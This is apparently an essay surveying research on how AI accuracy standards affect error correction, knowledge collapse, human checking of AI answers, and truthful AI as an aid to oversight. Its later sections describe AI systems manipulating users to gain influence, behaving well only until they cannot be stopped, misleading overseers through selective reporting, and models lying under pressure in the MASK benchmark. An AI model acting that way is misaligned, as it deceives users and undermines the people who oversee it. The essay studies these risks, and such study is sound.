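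At the start, researchers A, B, C and D think the new treatment has a 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent chance of being better. C and D therefore try it. Suppose it really is better, but both get discouraging results through bad luck. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds. D's odds start at 0.66 / 0.34, or about 1.94:

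D after both results: 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.86, a probability of 46 per cent

D after her own result only: 1.94 × 2/3 ≈ 1.29, a probability of 56 per cent

If all four share their results, D's confidence in the new treatment falls below 50 per cent along with the others'. They all stop using it, so they never discover the mistake. The chance of two discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

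Now put the four in a ring, where C and D each exchange results with A and B but not with each other.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After the results, all sharing | After the results, in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

In the ring, D keeps testing. If her next three results are encouraging, B sees them, rises to 59 per cent and starts testing too. One encouraging result from B would then bring C back to 51 per cent. The ring makes correction more likely but not certain, because D has a 40 per cent chance of getting another discouraging result next and giving up.

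Zollman ran 10,000 computer simulations for each of several larger groups. Groups linked in a ring found the better treatment most often, while fully connected groups found it least often but fastest. The wheel, a ring with one member linked to everyone, fell in between. He found that the total number of links made groups less likely to find the better treatment, rather than having one person at the centre. A chatbot that summarised every new trial for every doctor would add many links.

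Ulcer research may have gone through something similar. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and interest in a bacterial cause faded for decades. A chatbot that told every doctor his result would have described the evidence accurately.

### When fewer links help

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old treatment a 50 per cent success rate and the new one 50.1 per cent, which makes them very hard to tell apart. In groups of ten, with each researcher treating 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

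The ring also helped larger groups less, because they collected more evidence. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs, and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, while the fully connected group took 20. In medicine, that delay would keep many patients on the worse treatment to avoid an error that occurs in fewer than one run in a hundred.

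Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication between researchers helps only when a question is hard because the options are similar, there are few researchers, or the samples are small. Even then, they prefer other remedies. Some researchers could keep testing a treatment that looks unpromising, or the whole group could require more data before dropping it. Either way, researchers would keep gathering evidence and sharing all of it.

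Zollman's later survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), accepts that a variety of approaches has little value on easy problems, but models and laboratory experiments both suggest that it helps on hard ones. Zollman adds that individuals tend to explore too little, because a researcher who tests an unpopular idea bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

### When AI learns from the people it has taught

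Zollman's researchers at least get their results from patients. But people who learn from a chatbot may write down what it told them, and a developer may then train the next model on their writing. In the new model's training data, its predecessor's answer would look like further human evidence.

Removing AI-generated text from the training data would not break this loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article herself. No AI detector would flag the article, but its list came from the model. Writers who all rely on Google's top results can cause the same problem without AI, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

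Suppose 10 per cent of what people write about ulcers mentions a possible bacterial cause. Half of all new writing draws on AI, and the other half mentions bacteria as often as before. If the AI mentions bacteria at a fraction r of the rate in its training text, the share changes with each new model as follows:

new share = old share × (0.5 + 0.5r)

| How often the AI mentions the minority view | Share of writing after five models |
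|---|---|
| As often as its training text (r = 1) | 10% |
| Half as often (r = 0.5) | 2.4% |
| Never (r = 0) | 0.3% |

An accuracy standard could raise or lower r. If evaluators marked the bacterial theory as false, training would lower r towards 0. If they rewarded AI systems for reporting minority views fairly, r would stay near 1. The calculation leaves out new experiments, which could raise the share again at any time.

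Peterson calls this kind of narrowing "knowledge collapse". According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), he defines it as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. In his model, AI answers are easier to get than a search through the full range of sources, so people have to judge whether the rarer information is worth the extra effort. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the loop he describes: language models produce text near the centre of what they learned, people mostly encounter that text, and their own writing then narrows what later models learn.

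In a related model, people make less effort as AI does more for them, so they add less to shared knowledge. According to *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), whether that knowledge collapses depends on how much their effort falls, which was not measured for the model. The model also relies on the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is getting harder to defend.

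*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn for themselves, copy one another or copy an AI system that tracked the population's average. The simulation addresses Rogers' paradox: easy copying need not leave a population better off, because as more people copy, fewer check whether the copied information is still right. The paradox remained when the AI system was added, but disappeared when people could learn for themselves whenever a copied answer failed. That remedy requires people to notice the failure, which is easier with a recipe than with a theory about ulcers.

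### Locking in a false belief

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines whether the loop could make a whole population confident of something false. In its mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. People report their estimates to the AI, which combines them and sends back the result. Each person treats that result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimate, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from this double-counted evidence and passes it on to everyone.

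Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's. The group locks in a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, old evidence gains weight each time it passes through the loop, until new measurements have almost no effect. At or below it, the group's estimate converges on the truth. With 100 people and one AI system, lock-in occurs if both weights are just over 0.1.

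The theorem proves that the group will not settle on exactly the right number, but it doesn't show how far off the group will be. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the crowd gets bigger, so a large population does not guarantee lock-in. They leave open to what extent fact-checking, or AI abilities that do not come from human opinions, would move the group back towards the truth.

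Their simulation used opinions instead of numbers. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people who started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an expert that summarised everyone's opinions and sent the summary back to them. One topic was whether Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. The simulated people began in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all their opinions were close to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on the other three topics also gathered near one extreme.

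This shows that the loop can produce agreement among copies of a language model instructed to trust an expert. Real people may be more stubborn. The simulated people received no new evidence, and the topics were mostly matters of opinion, so the simulation can't show a group locking in a factual error.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

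The timing was more suggestive. There were enough data for three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend in variety turned downwards on all three. Gradual changes in the website's users would not usually cause a sudden turn on those dates. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after the switches, but only two were statistically significant.

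Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The newer versions may simply have encouraged different kinds of requests. The data also don't show whether those versions had learned from these users, or whether the users' beliefs changed. Less variety doesn't necessarily mean more error, since a group's beliefs also become less varied when it gives up a myth.

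### How similar AI answers are

The loop would narrow knowledge faster if different AI systems gave much the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that they often do when a prompt has no single right answer. In one example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their responses fell into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, recorded what each response compared time to and did not find two clusters. They also object that the earlier paper judged similarity by comparing responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, since any two metaphors about time will look alike by that standard. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. They do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

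Similar metaphors would do little to keep errors from being corrected. The variety of factual claims matters more, and *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measures it directly. Every system it tested gave a narrower range of information than a basic web search. But newer models generally gave a wider range than older ones, and letting a model look up documents also widened the range. On topics about particular countries, what the models had learned in training matched the English Wikipedia better than the Wikipedia in the local language.

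The trend towards more variety counts against a simple version of knowledge collapse, in which each new model contains less knowledge than the last. But people could still see a narrower range of information if they replaced web searches with chatbots whose answers were becoming more varied but were still less varied than search results.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often reduced a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. An evaluator who marked answers one at a time would miss this narrowing. For example, a model that always proved Pythagoras's theorem in the same way would get full marks every time, although mathematicians know hundreds of proofs.

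### How AI could speed up correction

AI systems could also help people find errors faster. They can compare a claim with far more papers than any researcher could read, and identify where a textbook still relies on a study that later work has contradicted. Mathematicians already use proof assistants to catch errors.

AI systems could also test neglected ideas. Researchers often avoid these because failure could hurt their careers, but an AI system doesn't face that risk and can search old data for evidence of an unpopular theory. That would supply some of the extra exploration that Rosenstock and colleagues recommend. However, software could not have replaced the slowest part of the ulcer research, which was treating patients and waiting to see whether their ulcers came back.

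Finally, AI systems could show dissenting views to people who would never have looked for them. Evans and colleagues say that AI systems should be encouraged, not just permitted, to propose alternative views and theories, as long as they are truthful. A chatbot in 1981 could have told a doctor that acid was the accepted explanation for ulcers, that researchers had occasionally reported bacteria in the stomach, and that Palmer had found none.

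The best evidence so far on AI correcting false beliefs comes from GPT-4 Turbo talking people out of conspiracy theories. This moved them towards what experts already accepted, which a shared standard would make easier. Correcting the ulcer error was different because doctors had to move away from what experts accepted. An AI system that is good at the first kind of correction could be bad at the second if its developer trained it to treat expert agreement as the final test.

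### Features that decide the outcome

The most important choice is whether a standard fixes conclusions or methods. Zollman's survey describes a game that shows why. A bag holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Players take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the three players before you all said "red". It would be sensible for you to say "red" too, and for everyone after you to do the same. The group can therefore agree on red when the bag is mostly blue, even if most of the marbles they drew were blue.

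If the players announced the marbles they drew instead of their guesses, they could count the marbles and correct the mistake. An AI system that gives only the accepted conclusion is like a player who announces only a guess. If it also reports the evidence, including evidence against the conclusion, readers can notice when the balance of evidence has changed. A standard based on methods would reward reporting the evidence, though such a standard is harder to apply where nobody can check the result soon.

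Showing the evidence does not ensure that errors get corrected. Zollman's four researchers saw all the evidence and still dropped the better treatment, because they stopped collecting more. Evaluators therefore need a reason to reopen settled questions. Weak precedent carries political risks, but it leaves them free to do so. Regular reviews would help more if evaluators chose some rulings at random instead of waiting for complaints, since nobody complains about an error that everyone shares.

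The simulations suggest that variety matters on hard questions, but reviewing only those could miss errors on questions that people wrongly think are easy. In 1981 the cause of ulcers looked like an easy question that doctors had already answered. Mill warned against exempting a doctrine from challenge merely because people are sure that it is certain. Random reviews are one way to act on that warning without reopening every question.

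Having several standards would help correct errors only if the models or their evaluators used different evidence. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues in its title for variety among models, but five medical boards working from the textbooks of 1981 would all have approved the acid explanation. Separate standards also slow the spread of good answers, as the ring did, and can leave people in opposing camps. A single standard with money set aside for testing unpopular theories would probably correct more errors than five based on the same textbooks.

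Evaluators could also state, for each settled answer, what result would change their minds. In 1981, they might have written that they would reconsider their answer on ulcers if someone grew a bacterium from patients' stomachs and found that killing it stopped the ulcers from returning. But they might not have thought of that test, so outsiders would need a way to propose their own.

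## Why people may check reliable systems less

An outsider can propose a test of a settled answer only if she suspects it might be wrong. Overseeing an AI system's answers means noticing errors and correcting them before they do harm. A good accuracy standard would leave fewer errors, but it might also give people less reason to look for them.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a pharmacist asks a language model about drug interactions and can look up each answer in a reference book. Looking one up costs her c in time. The answer has a probability p of being wrong, she catches a wrong answer with probability d if she looks, and each error that gets through costs L. Checking saves her p × d × L on average, so it is worthwhile when

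p × d × L > c, or p > c / (d × L)

If a check costs a user $1, an uncaught error costs her $100, and she catches 80 per cent of the errors in the answers she checks, then checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 1 / (0.8 × 100), or 1.25 per cent. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, she checks every answer and misses a fifth of the errors. If its developer then halves the error rate to 1 per cent, a check saves her only $0.80 on average, which is less than it costs, so she stops checking.

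| Error rate | Does she check? | Uncaught errors | Cost of checking | Cost of errors | Total cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1% | No | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3% | No | 0.3% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The model now makes half as many errors, yet two and a half times as many get through. The pharmacist is still better off because her total cost falls from 1.4 to 1.0, whereas it would have been 1.2 if she had kept checking. Uncaught errors increase only in a middle range of error rates. Once the error rate drops below 0.4 per cent, fewer errors get through than when she was checking everything.

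### When the total cost rises

The pharmacist's decision works out well because the example assumes that she bears the whole loss from an error. In practice, her patients would bear most of it. If 20 of the 100 falls on her, as complaints and lost business, and 80 on the patient, she checks only when the error rate is above 6.25 per cent. At 7 per cent she checks, and the total loss to her and her patients is 2.4 per answer. If the rate improves to 5 per cent, she stops checking, and the total rises to 5.0. Her own share falls from 1.28 to 1.0, so she has no reason to regret stopping.

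Correlated errors can also lead people to check too little, because each person considers only her own benefit from checking. Suppose 1,000 pharmacists get the same answer from the same model, with a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong for all of them. Each would have to spend 1 on a check that saves her 0.8 on average, so nobody checks. But if one pharmacist checked and could warn the rest, her check would save the group 800 on average.

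She may also underestimate the loss from an error. If she thinks it is 50 when it is really 100, she will stop checking at any error rate below 2.5 per cent. At an error rate of 2 per cent, her average loss would then be 2.0 per answer, compared with 1.4 if she checked. Underestimating the error rate has the same effect, and is easy to do because an error she doesn't discover looks to her like a correct answer. Once she has stopped checking, she has no way to notice if an update makes the model worse.

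### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Engineers met these problems in factories and cockpits long before language models existed. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine does it properly. People find it very hard to keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they no longer practise, and they need those skills most when the machine fails.

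In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a flight simulator to test how an automatic system's reliability affects how well people monitor it. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the system watched for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while the others caught about four-fifths. When monitoring was their only task, participants with a constant-reliability system caught nearly all of the failures.

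The checking rule explains part of this, since each check takes time away from people's other work. It does not explain why people also became inattentive when the system was consistently poor. Consistent performance, whether good or poor, seems to have made people less attentive.

The rule also treats the chance of catching an error as fixed, but that chance can fall as errors become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Judging a medical claim is a different task, but if the result carries over, a more accurate system would give people less reason to check and make each check less likely to catch an error that is present.

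### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), tested the effect of an AI's accuracy. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's real score. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time, and he told them which kind they had. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and he analysed their decisions on the other 32.

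His mathematical model predicts that a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions. In the model, a recruiter can always reach the right decision by making an effort, but makes that effort only if the algorithm leaves enough doubt. The recruiter always works hard and decides correctly when the algorithm is useless, and can decide correctly without effort when it is perfect. Mistakes happen in between, when the algorithm is good enough for the recruiter to relax but still sometimes wrong.

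The recruiters behaved partly as the model predicts. Those with the 85 per cent algorithm spent less time on each application than those with the 75 per cent one, and followed its advice more often. They also did slightly worse, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point score that took the recruiters' confidence into account, not in the count of right and wrong decisions.

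Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates those counts from the paper's results.

| Who decided | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Recruiters alone | 72.3% |
| Recruiters with the weaker algorithm | 75.4% |
| Recruiters with the better algorithm | 74.4% |
| The better algorithm alone | 85% |

Dell'Acqua found that both algorithms helped recruiters. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Collins quotes, says instead that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Collins doubts that the difference between the two algorithms would replicate, because it only just reached significance and the instructions differed in more than the percentages. One group read that the company was "very pleased" with the algorithm's choices, and the other read that it was "pleased". He is more confident in the finding about time and effort, which matters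 most for oversight.

His estimates also suggest that recruiters with the better algorithm overruled it too often. The checking rule omits this danger because it assumes that a checker never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose the pharmacist's model is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and she catches 80 per cent of its errors but also changes 2 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Her checks would remove 0.8 errors per hundred answers and add almost two, so they would do more harm than good even if they took no time or effort.

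### Accepting wrong answers

Dell'Acqua's algorithms made recommendations about job applicants, whereas a chatbot also explains its answers and can sound confident when it is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, chosen at random. When it was wrong, it gave the tempting answer with a short explanation.

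In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly. People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, although about half its answers were wrong.

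Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to describe people adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. They distinguish it from deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator. But following a wrong answer does not prove that someone surrendered, because more than half the answers from people without a chatbot were also wrong. Some participants who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone.

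The chatbot also helped on average. If it is right on a fraction r of the puzzles, and people use it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy is

71.0 × r + 31.5 × (1 − r)

This exceeds 45.8 per cent once r passes about 0.36. A chatbot that was right 99 times in 100 would therefore raise people's scores considerably, even if they rarely questioned it. The experiment shows that people are poor at catching a chatbot's errors, but it doesn't show that they would be better off without one. It also didn't vary how often the chatbot was right, so it can't show whether people check less as a system improves. The nearest evidence is that participants who said they trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong answers.

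People can also limit the damage from an error by admitting they do not know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask it declined 6 per cent. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

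The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do above search results. People who were not paid for accuracy declined to answer 35 per cent of the questions when they saw no advice and 1 per cent when it was on the screen.

Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI unreliable so that nobody could explain the results as sensible trust in a good tool. But the participants didn't know it was unreliable. Someone whose chatbot is usually right could reasonably expect it to know the colour of a uniform, and the experiment gave them no evidence to the contrary. The results are a better guide to what happens when a trusted system fails on an unfamiliar kind of question than to everyday use.

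In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true from false. It often said it was unsure about true headlines, and it labelled some of them false. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure. Current models are much better informed, so the study is more useful as a warning about how people interpret an AI's doubts than as a measure of AI fact-checking.

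Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mainly from self-reports. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. This fits the checking rule, since people have less reason to look for errors when they think errors are rare, and more reason when they expect to catch them. But a survey can't show whether the confidence or the level of critical thinking came first, and people may not remember accurately how hard they thought.

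### Losing the skill to check

A person who rarely checks may also become worse at checking. In a 2025 study that Shaw and Nave cite as an example of "deskilling", Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths on the screen. They included only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

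That is a large drop among experienced doctors within a few months. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so some of the drop could be due to changes in which patients were examined without AI or in the clinics' workload. The AI also recognised images instead of answering questions, so the result may not apply to a pharmacist who stopped using her reference book. She might forget how to find things in it, or pick it up again with little trouble.

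If skill does fade, the checking rule produces a loop. When the pharmacist's chance of catching an error falls from 80 to 64 per cent, her threshold rises from 1.25 to about 1.56 per cent. She then stops checking some systems that she would have checked before, gets less practice and loses more skill. She might remain better off as long as the AI is available and accurate, but if it fails or changes, she can no longer do the work as well as she did before she had it.

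### Too much trust and too little

People can also trust AI too little, as some of Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when they rejected recommendations from the algorithm that was always right. Collman argues that this mistake tends to correct itself. A company that refuses to use reliable AI gives up profits that its competitors earn, which pressures it to change. A company that trusts AI too much may not face that pressure, because it can do well for years without noticing the harm.

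Collman is most worried about systems that manipulate people. Users would soon stop trusting an AI that stole from them, but they would keep trusting one that made them richer while increasing its influence over how they spent the money. Collman points out that anyone who can reliably manipulate a person gains by making that person more powerful, so a user's success could be a sign that the AI is in control. He fears that an accuracy standard would raise trust in such systems without stopping them, because they could mislead with true statements.

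He therefore thinks society should err towards too little trust, which is easier to recover from. He admits that this would be hard to organise, since a cautious company would lose business to less cautious ones. This is the same economic pressure that corrects too little trust.

His argument is strongest where errors stay hidden. If a chatbot recommends a restaurant that has closed, the user finds out and trusts it less, but if it leaves out a useful treatment, she may never know. Psychologists have found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, but that reaction depends on seeing the mistake. Most experiments on trust have lasted less than an hour, so they cannot show whether too much trust lasts longer than too little.

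Evans and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that total harm could fall even if greater trust made the remaining falsehoods more damaging, because frequent small harms can add up to more than rare large ones. For example, if a standard cut uncaught falsehoods to a twentieth, total harm would fall as long as the average harm from each one grew less than twentyfold.

They add that people can still take extra precautions when there is a standard. Where the stakes are high, people could check an answer against other sources before acting on it, or require the system to meet further safety conditions. The checking rule supports this, because raising the cost of an error from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold from 1.25 per cent to 0.0125 per cent. The pharmacist should then check any system that is wrong more than once in 8,000 answers.

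This is a good reply to the worry about rare errors, as long as people recognise which decisions are high-stakes and those who would suffer the loss can insist on a check. A hospital can write such a check into its procedures, but a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home has nobody to require one. The reply does less to answer Collman's worry about manipulation, because it concerns the total harm from falsehoods, which would not increase if a system gained influence through true statements.

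### Ways to keep people checking

The simplest remedy is to make errors matter more to the checker. In their last experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. They still did much worse on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong (45.5 per cent solved) than on a puzzle they had to solve without it (64.2 per cent).

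Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for each right answer and charged them ten cents for each wrong one, but gave no feedback. In one experiment, this raised the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer from 2 to 8 per cent, while people who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41 per cent. Comparing this with Shaw and Nave's study suggests that feedback may explain much of the effect they found, though the two tasks were very different. Feedback is also harder to provide than incentives, since an employer who already knew the right answers would not need anyone to check the AI's.

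Planted errors are one way round this. Airport security software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. A hospital could do the same with false answers about drugs. Suppose the real error rate is 1 per cent and the hospital plants one false answer in every hundred, charging the pharmacist 30 for each planted error she misses. A check now saves her

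0.8 × (1% × 100 + 1% × 30) = 1.04

This is slightly more than the check costs, so she checks again, and uncaught real errors fall from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Getting her to check again would be a waste if an error cost only 100 in total, since she would have been right to stop. It makes sense where patients bear losses she does not feel, or where catching one error could warn many other users.

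Planting errors has its own dangers. The hospital would have to make sure that no planted answer ever reached a patient, and it should use separate software to plant them, so that the AI system never had to break its accuracy standard. The planted errors would also need to resemble real ones, or the pharmacist would learn to spot only the fakes. And a hospital can plant only errors that it knows to be errors, so in 1981 no hospital would have planted the claim that acid causes most ulcers, because doctors still believed it.

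Collman proposes something similar for the public. He would like every user to be misled by a system that meets the standard, in a setting where this does no serious harm, and to find out afterwards. He thinks this would teach people the limits of a standard better than a written warning. It might also lead some of them to distrust the system on questions where it is reliable.

If the system displayed its confidence, people could focus their checks on doubtful answers. Suppose 5 per cent of questions are hard, and a model gets 10 per cent of those wrong and about 0.5 per cent of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 1 per cent, so the pharmacist would not check every answer. If the display identified the hard questions, she could check only those. Her total cost per answer would fall from 1.0 to about 0.65, and uncaught errors would fall from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

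People respond to at least some signals of an AI's uncertainty. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which AI answers to medical questions came with either first-person or impersonal expressions of doubt. The first-person wording "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately, while impersonal wording had a weaker effect. These signals help only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its errors. On a mistake that everyone shares, the model would express high confidence and discourage people from checking.

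The most demanding remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Suppose a doctor is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 99 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 10.8 per cent of questions:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.108

Those disagreements include nine-tenths of the AI's errors, so a second doctor could find most of the errors by examining about one case in nine. But the AI is right in 92 per cent of the disagreements. If the first doctor overruled it each time, the final answers would be no better than her own.

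"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave people AI advice about the nutrients in meals. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it than when the advice came with an explanation. They disliked the designs that worked best, so a company competing for customers would be tempted to drop them.

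Recording a judgement first also takes as long as doing the job without AI, which removes much of the reason for using AI. A clinic could require doctors to do this only for a random sample of cases and for the most serious ones. That would give doctors regular practice and let the clinic keep estimating how often they and the AI disagree. The estimate would be less useful if the doctors had learned medicine from the same AI, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

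## How truthful systems could help people oversee AI

People could ask a truthful AI system about work they cannot check themselves. This is the main reason to expect truthful AI to strengthen oversight, even if people check routine answers less. For example, a pharmacist can look up a drug interaction in a reference book. But if an AI system rewrites the program that calculates her hospital's drug doses, she cannot check the work because she cannot read code. If the system answers questions truthfully, she can ask which formulas it changed, which tests it skipped and whether any patient would now get a different dose.

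Truthful reports would also help the hospital's programmers choose what to check. Suppose the system changed 400 parts of the program and left 10 untested, and a programmer has time to examine 20. If she picks 20 at random, she has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all 10. If the system reports which parts it did not test, she can examine all 10 and still have time for 10 others.

### Questions a truthful system could answer

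Evans and colleagues suggest asking a system about its own future conduct, such as whether it would ever knowingly do something the user would disapprove of if she knew the facts. A system that behaved well only until people could no longer stop it should have the information to answer, so a false "no" would be an unusually clear violation of a truthfulness standard. But they doubt such truthfulness would be easy to achieve. A system may have many interacting parts and a poor understanding of itself. Evaluators can also reward true answers only if they can tell which answers are true, and for questions like this they may need better ways to read a model's internal workings.

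A system can explain a claim by giving reasons to believe it or by describing how the system arrived at it. In the hospital's case, the system might cite a textbook to justify a dosing formula that it had actually copied from the old program. The pharmacist could use the citation to check that formula, but she wouldn't learn from it that the system might have copied other formulas too, including outdated ones.

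Evans and colleagues also point out that a system could still mislead people by choosing which consequences of its actions to report. People overseeing the system therefore need a guarantee that it will share everything relevant it knows, which a ban on false statements doesn't provide.

### Hilton's target

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), Jacob Hilton argued that building truthful language models would be good practice for controlling far more capable AI. He specified that the models must be useful for many kinds of text-based work and as good at it as the best systems of their time, so a developer could not succeed by building one that said very little.

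His 99.9 per cent target for unhedged claims applied to ordinary use. For deliberate attempts to elicit falsehoods, he added a test in which 90 per cent of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should fail to get a negligent falsehood out of it in ten exchanges of messages. He called both numbers provisional and thought developers could reach them without any fundamental new insight, by combining WebGPT's methods with debate and with training on questions designed to make the model fail.

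The target is stricter than it sounds for a short conversation and looser than it sounds for a long job. If the hospital's system described each of its 400 changes in one claim, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one negligent falsehood would be

1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33 per cent

Hilton's imagined assistant also did only tasks that required no side effects in the real world. Users of systems that run programs and change files need to know what those systems did as well as what they found.

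### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A system can give accurate answers about medicine and a false account of its own work. Most tests of truthfulness measure only accuracy, so a model that knows more gets a higher score whether or not it is honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure accuracy and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*.

They wrote 1,500 test cases, each about a fact with a known answer, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. They first asked a model about the fact in neutral terms, several times, to establish what it "believed". If its answers were inconsistent, they recorded no belief. They then gave the model a reason to say something false, for example by having it write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. Other AI models extracted the claim from each answer, and software compared them:

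- accuracy compares the model's belief with the truth
- honesty compares the model's statement under pressure with its belief

A model that gave the right poverty rate when asked neutrally and a lower one in the press statement would be accurate but dishonest.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. They list lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 27 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

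To check that these were really lies, the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6 per cent of the cases they had marked as honest or dishonest. So the model could often report a false statement it had just made once the pressure was removed.

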